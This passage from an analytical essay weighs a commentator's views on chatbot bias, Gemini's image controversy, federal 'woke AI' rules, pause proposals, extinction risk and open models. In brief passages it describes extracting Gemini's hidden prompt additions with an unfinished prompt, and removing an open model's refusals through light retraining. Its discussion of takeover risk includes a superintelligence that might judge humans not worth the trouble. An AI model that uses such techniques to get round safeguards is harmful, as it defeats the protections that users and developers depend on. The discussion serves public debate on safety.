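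Raghavan didn't say how the tuning worked. The most likely method is prompt rewriting, in which software adds words to a request before the image model receives it. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* explains that companies do this to compensate for training data with too little variety. One user seemed to reveal the added words by asking Gemini for a medieval English king with an unfinished prompt that ended "with a sign that says". The image showed a king holding a sign with the words "black african", which the user hadn't typed. Adding an ethnicity to every request for a person works well when the request is generic, such as for a dog walker, but badly when it is for a historical figure such as a pope.

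Stokes commented on this two years later, in the 2026 essay, writing, "Google's Gemini famously wouldn't even draw white people when it was launched." He offers it as proof that the big companies' chatbots are woke, and says the cause is the texts used at the end of training. Gemini doesn't fit that theory well if the trouble came from words that software added to users' requests, because choosing different texts wouldn't have changed those words. It is a better example of his first claim, since somebody at Google decided what "a person" should look like and hundreds of millions of potential users had no say in it.

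The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* attributes the pictures to "extremely brittle" technical fixes and treats talk of a woke conspiracy as paranoia. That is probably right about the popes, which embarrassed Google and served nobody, but it is less convincing about the aim behind the fix. Wanting a varied set of dog walkers is a judgment about how pictures ought to represent people, and many voters would call it political even if they share it. One expert quoted in The Week's *Is Google's new AI bot 'woke'?* went further, warning that historical accuracy itself could reinforce "the exclusionary status quo". That warning is a clear example of what Stokes objects to, but it was an outsider's opinion, and Google took the opposite view in its apology.

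As for the ethicists, the best known of them had left Google more than three years earlier, after a fight that Google won.

### The case for correcting a model

The ethicists answer the charge of censorship by arguing that an uncorrected model isn't neutral either. Its makers have already chosen the training data, and declining to correct the result is a further choice that also harms people. Brown, who writes for the libertarian magazine *Reason* and doesn't favor speech codes, mentions a 2021 report that Google image searches for "beautiful skin" and "professional hairstyles" returned mostly white people. Gemini's designers were overcorrecting for a real problem of this kind.

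The best-documented harms come from face recognition. Before Angwin interviewed her for *The Markup* about the risks of language models, Gebru had written *Gender Shades* with the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst was wrong about more than a third of darker-skinned women. A later study found bias in Amazon's Rekognition software, which Amazon was then marketing to police departments. Amazon called the study "misleading".

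Fixing a program that misreads faces doesn't restrict anyone's speech, so "language police" is the wrong name for people who do this work. Text is harder because what a chatbot says about immigration or religion mostly can't be checked against a right answer, as a face classifier's output can. The ethicists' evidence is weaker there, and Stokes's question about who decides is stronger.

Removing the correctors would not necessarily leave a neutral machine. Pasha Kamyshev, a former technology worker on Stokes's side of the culture war, makes this point in Blaze Media's *Trump and Elon want TRUTH online. AI feeds on bias*. Stokes blames the last stage of training for the chatbots' politics, but Kamyshev thinks most of the slant comes from the data, and he dreads an "eternal Redditor". His 40% figure for Reddit's influence refers to the sites that AI systems cite in their answers, not to their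 training data. Still, he and Bender agree that models pick up prejudices from their training data, and both point to Reddit as a source. They differ only about whose prejudices Reddit contains.

### When the government chooses

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity and to admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids a model from slanting its answers toward dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cites as one of its reasons a model that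 changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings.

The order covers purchasing, so a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it. But most large developers want to sell to the government and would rather not maintain a separate model for one customer. Branch, of the campaign group Public Citizen, calls the result "state-managed truth". That overstates a procurement rule, but the order does have officials judge which views count as dogma, and the only dogma it names is one of the left. The disclosure exception is its most sensible part, because it lets a company keep its judgments as long as users can find out what they are.

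Other officials have used subpoenas and threats of investigation. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that in March 2025 Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. That July, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened to investigate OpenAI because ChatGPT had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answer "objectively" wrong, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, and cited the moving of the American embassy to Jerusalem. Although the embassy's location is a fact, the ranking is an opinion, and an attorney general has more power than an AI ethicist to act against opinions he dislikes.

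## His views on extinction risk, regulation and open models

Stokes thought the pause letter's demand was impossible to meet. In virology, "gain of function" research alters a virus to learn what would make it spread faster or do more damage. Stokes uses the term for research that makes AI models more capable. In a thread preserved on Upcarta about his March 2023 essay, he writes that "you either pause all AI development, or gain-of-function proceeds", and he calls the letter's proposal to stop only this research while other AI work continues "fundamentally nonsensical".

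He says he reached this view from Sam Altman's interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman and from what Altman had said consistently elsewhere. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on labelers' preferences, as the way OpenAI aligns a model with what humans want. He also says it makes the model more useful, with "remarkably little data". This would suit Stokes's argument because the same procedure counts as both safety work and product improvement, so a laboratory that stopped building bigger models but kept collecting feedback would still end up with something better to sell.

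That is a difficulty for any rule that sorts research by its purpose. But the letter's request, as quoted in *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), covered only "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". Training such a system takes many chips running for a long time, and an inspector could look for that without asking what anyone intended. As Stokes argued, "more powerful" is a bad measure, but a limit on computing power would be a workable substitute.

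Nor does a leaky pause have to be a useless one. If a share s of progress depends on the paused work, a pause of length T postpones a given capability by roughly

delay ≈ s × T

If s is one half, a six-month pause gains three months. The gain would be smaller if researchers saved up ideas and caught up quickly afterwards. Stokes has good reason to say that s is less than 1. But to show that a partial pause is pointless, he would have to show that s is close to zero, which is a claim about how AI research works, not about whether the letter makes sense.

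### Anthropic's six-week delay

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory paused. Anthropic tried the idea on a small scale three and a half years later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in the second part of an essay calling for slower AI development that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Smaller-scale research continued. In the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights.

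This is close to the partial pause that Stokes called incoherent. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI might advance, modeled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Dividing that by 42 days implies an s of about 0.05 to 0.07.

Stokes could fairly claim this as support. The laboratory stopped its most conspicuous activity, the rest of the work went on, and almost all the progress arrived on schedule. But the estimate is for one company. The letter asked every laboratory to stop for six months, and a delay at Anthropic doesn't slow OpenAI or Google. The estimate also comes from a model, and the modelers have strong views about what drives progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect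 AI systems to take over AI research during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Someone who thought progress depended mainly on ever larger training runs would presumably estimate a longer delay. And the figure of two to three days measures only how much the pause slows progress. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, it will have got what Amodei says it wanted, even if progress barely slows.

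A different restriction does much better in the same group's modeling. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest model. A 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. They present these figures as disappointing, because Amodei had hoped to buy "an extra year or two" and researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. But the figures are awkward for Stokes's argument, because a rule that leaves most AI work alone still delays superintelligence by months in this modeling. The rule restricts which AI model researchers may use, so it doesn't require sorting their projects into safe and dangerous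 ones. The figures concern a different outcome from the two-to-three-day estimate, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

Even if Stokes is right that the choice is all or nothing, that doesn't settle which to choose. Stokes chose "nothing". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is equally impatient with half measures but draws the opposite conclusion. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the 50 to 85. He advises stopping the car. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal, resuming slowly if China refused one.

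### No pause button

In "Should We Pause AI?" (City Journal, April 2023), Stokes gave his reasons for choosing nothing. The first is what people in the field call a capability overhang. Programmers were nowhere near exhausting what existing models could do, so much social disruption was coming even if all research stopped the next day. That is probably true, but it is little help in deciding whether to build stronger models, and it could even be a reason to adjust to the existing ones first.

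His second reason is that the pause button doesn't exist. He argued that no global authority could get every government to agree, and that international cooperation was getting worse. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which also says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". But where Stokes treated that lack as fixed, the signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools.

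Stokes says the main safety question is who reaches the higher levels of capability first, and that humanity would be "far less safe" if the debate caused America to lose the race to its rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* shows how someone could accept this and still want a pause. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could stop for 1.9999 years, use the time for alignment research, and still finish first. The figure is jokingly precise, and nobody knows how big the lead is or when AI will become dangerous. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, which would leave little time for a pause.

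The race argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. In the same article, Stokes asks whether a superintelligent machine would value human flourishing or "quickly conclude that our continued existence is more trouble than it's worth". He doesn't answer, but says that if people had a rigorous way to characterize superintelligence, they might have some hope of answering before they switched such a machine on. If the machine might decide that humans aren't worth the trouble, it matters much less which country builds it.

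### Yudkowsky, and the risks he takes seriously

A White House briefing prompted Stokes's City Journal article. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that without a halt to AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die", and the press secretary laughed, according to Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*. Stokes "saw nothing to chuckle at", though he didn't agree with Yudkowsky. He feared that dire predictions would lead governments to halt a technology with immense potential. He described his own worry, which put him among the safetyists on his map, as large industrial accidents arising from misuse.

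In May 2023 Stokes replied to an article by Jon Askonas, a politics professor who also wrote for *Return*, and the economist Samuel Hammond. The article was most likely "Common Sense on AI", which begins with the call for a six-month moratorium; American Affairs' *Jon Askonas* lists it among his articles. Stokes's reply, RealClearBooks' *AI Will Make Spam Worse* (2023), endorses their general approach of concentrating on risks that people can foresee and manage, and not letting fear of an apocalypse become an argument for a "global, anti-AI Leviathan".

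Stokes made worries about phishing and disinformation a mark of the camp he calls the "language police". Two months later, he counted the power of language models to increase spam, phishing and disinformation among "the risks we all know are there", though he objects to some of the camp's remedies. If everyone knows about these risks, worrying about them can't be what sets one camp apart from the others, although a person can accept a danger and still dislike the people who campaign about it.

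### Agnosticism and the Riemann hypothesis

Stokes was still cheerful when he returned to the subject in 2025. That June he and Julie Fredrickson spoke at the Doomer Optimism Campout in Wyoming, where, according to the newsletter's front page, they handed out "AI whitepills", or reasons for hope, to farmers, academics, dissidents and several admirers of "Uncle Ted" (Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber). In September he published "Why I Am Agnostic About AGI & ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In the opening, which Reletter reproduces, he writes that when people ask whether either is imminent he always says he is "extremely skeptical that we're close", but he concedes that there is something "tribal" about this answer. In the subtitle he says that he doesn't know whether such machines are possible or when they might come, "and neither does anyone else", so he doesn't tend to get worked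 up about it.

Few people in this debate admit, as Stokes does, that their stock answer is partly a way to show which camp they belong to, and his agnosticism is a better position than the skepticism it replaced. But not knowing is a poor reason for calm. A homeowner who doesn't know whether the wiring is sound has more reason to call an electrician than one who has checked it. To justify calm, Stokes needs a reason to think that the risk is small or that worrying can't reduce it. His 2023 point about the missing pause button is the closest he comes to the second.

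Stokes's July 2025 post, "The Latent State Window and the Limits of Reasoning in LLMs", examined then-recent papers on where LLMs' reasoning fails. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

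The proof shows that the limits a paper found in some 2025 model aren't a ceiling on what later systems can work out by reasoning, though it doesn't refute the paper. The proof is harder to reconcile with the stock answer that we aren't close, because Stokes himself wrote in City Journal in April 2023 that one or more models already seemed close to beating every test of cognitive ability and to "outperforming our best mathematicians at inventing new mathematics", or the best scientists at discovering new science. He added that insiders would call such a model a superintelligence. This was a bold claim at the time, and much of the mathematical part has since happened.

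It is still an open question whether AI meets the rest of the definition. Alpöge made a real contribution to the work, and machines can check answers in mathematics, which they can't reliably do in a newsroom or a hospital. Stokes also quotes OpenAI's definition of general intelligence, which requires systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Proving one theorem, even a famous one, doesn't show that a system can do this.

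Stokes has a stronger case on timing. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November all the forecasters there expected it in 2027. Such a large change in three months shows that they don't know the date. But they now expect it sooner, which weakens the case for staying calm because it is far away.

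### Rules he expected to regret

Stokes begins his essay *How To Regulate AI, If You Must* (2023), which RealClearBooks excerpted that June, by predicting that governments will certainly regulate AI because it is so powerful. He is also certain that the first rules will be bad, because AI is so new that lawmakers will be "fighting the last war", and that the result will be a net loss for humanity. He adds that he is "by and large not a fan" of the people making the rules.

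Still, he sees an "incredible opportunity". He asks people who build AI or write about it, himself included, to use the moment to set the terms of a debate that will last for generations. He writes in the essay's subtitle that the rules are coming and should "lead to a future we want". Stokes would soon be selling AI tools, if he wasn't already, so he was asking for influence for people like himself. They know things that legislators don't, but they also have the most to gain from light rules.

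Stokes moves too quickly from "new" to "certainly harmful". A backward-looking rule can work on a new machine if the danger is an old one. One of his own examples of an AI accident is a medical model that keeps getting drug interactions wrong, and regulators have long experience of making companies test products that might poison patients. He had also just endorsed a focus on foreseeable risks, which are the ones a backward-looking rule is most likely to catch.

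The first big federal attempt came four months later. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than the models of the day had used. Stokes's phrase fits this threshold fairly well, because developers soon found that models could also improve by doing more computing while they answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. But the order mostly required paperwork, and President Trump revoked it after fifteen months, in January 2025, so the rule was clumsy but far from a disaster for humanity.

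Stokes was certain that rules would come, and so far he has been only partly right. States have passed laws, but the main federal safety measure of late 2026 is a voluntary accord. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

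Eight days after the regulation essay, the newsletter published "To De-Risk AI, The Government Must Accelerate Knowledge Production". The front page lists it under Stokes's name but describes it as a guest post about risks short of extinction, so the proposal in its title is the guest's, not Stokes's.

### Open models

Stokes's argument about open models is mostly about who would hold power without them. In City Journal he asks whether it is riskier to let everybody have "full, open-source access" to the strongest models or to reserve them for "a select, powerful few companies or institutions". He doesn't answer the question there, but his wording leans toward open access, which fits his warning earlier that year that a handful of technology companies could agree to treat model files as contraband. His complaint about unelected engineers deciding what chatbots may say also favors open models,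 because if anyone can download and retrain a model, no single company controls what it says.

The standard objection starts from that same freedom. Anyone with a model's weights can weaken its refusals by training it a little further on examples in which it answers requests it used to refuse. Altman's remark to Fridman about "remarkably little data" supports this objection, because behavior that takes little data to add may also take little to remove. Testing only the released version of an open model is therefore not enough. The safety case has to cover every version that a stranger could easily make from it, and the developer can't recall the weights if the case turns out to be wrong.

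The objection about stripped safeguards has little bearing on the accidents Stokes worries about. A factory that connects a badly understood model to its machinery isn't trying to defeat the model's refusals, and it might be safer with a copy it can test at length and keep unchanged than with a rented one that the supplier updates. The objection is much stronger for deliberate misuse, such as help with a weapon. Asking who else would hold the power doesn't answer it, because a model that helps anyone make a pathogen would be bad even though control of AI by a few companies would also be bad.

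By late 2026 the choice had also become tied to Stokes's other concern, the race. American companies large and small were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, easy to customize and good at the work. The Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples in a 20 November report, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

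In 2023 Stokes could favor both wide access and an American lead without noticing a conflict. Now much of that access comes from Chinese models. They have weakened the control of the select few, as he would wish, but have also made American firms dependent on Chinese developers for the next version. The chairs also recommend building up American open models, which would ease the conflict but would not stop people from stripping safeguards, since anyone can retrain an American model as easily as a Chinese one.
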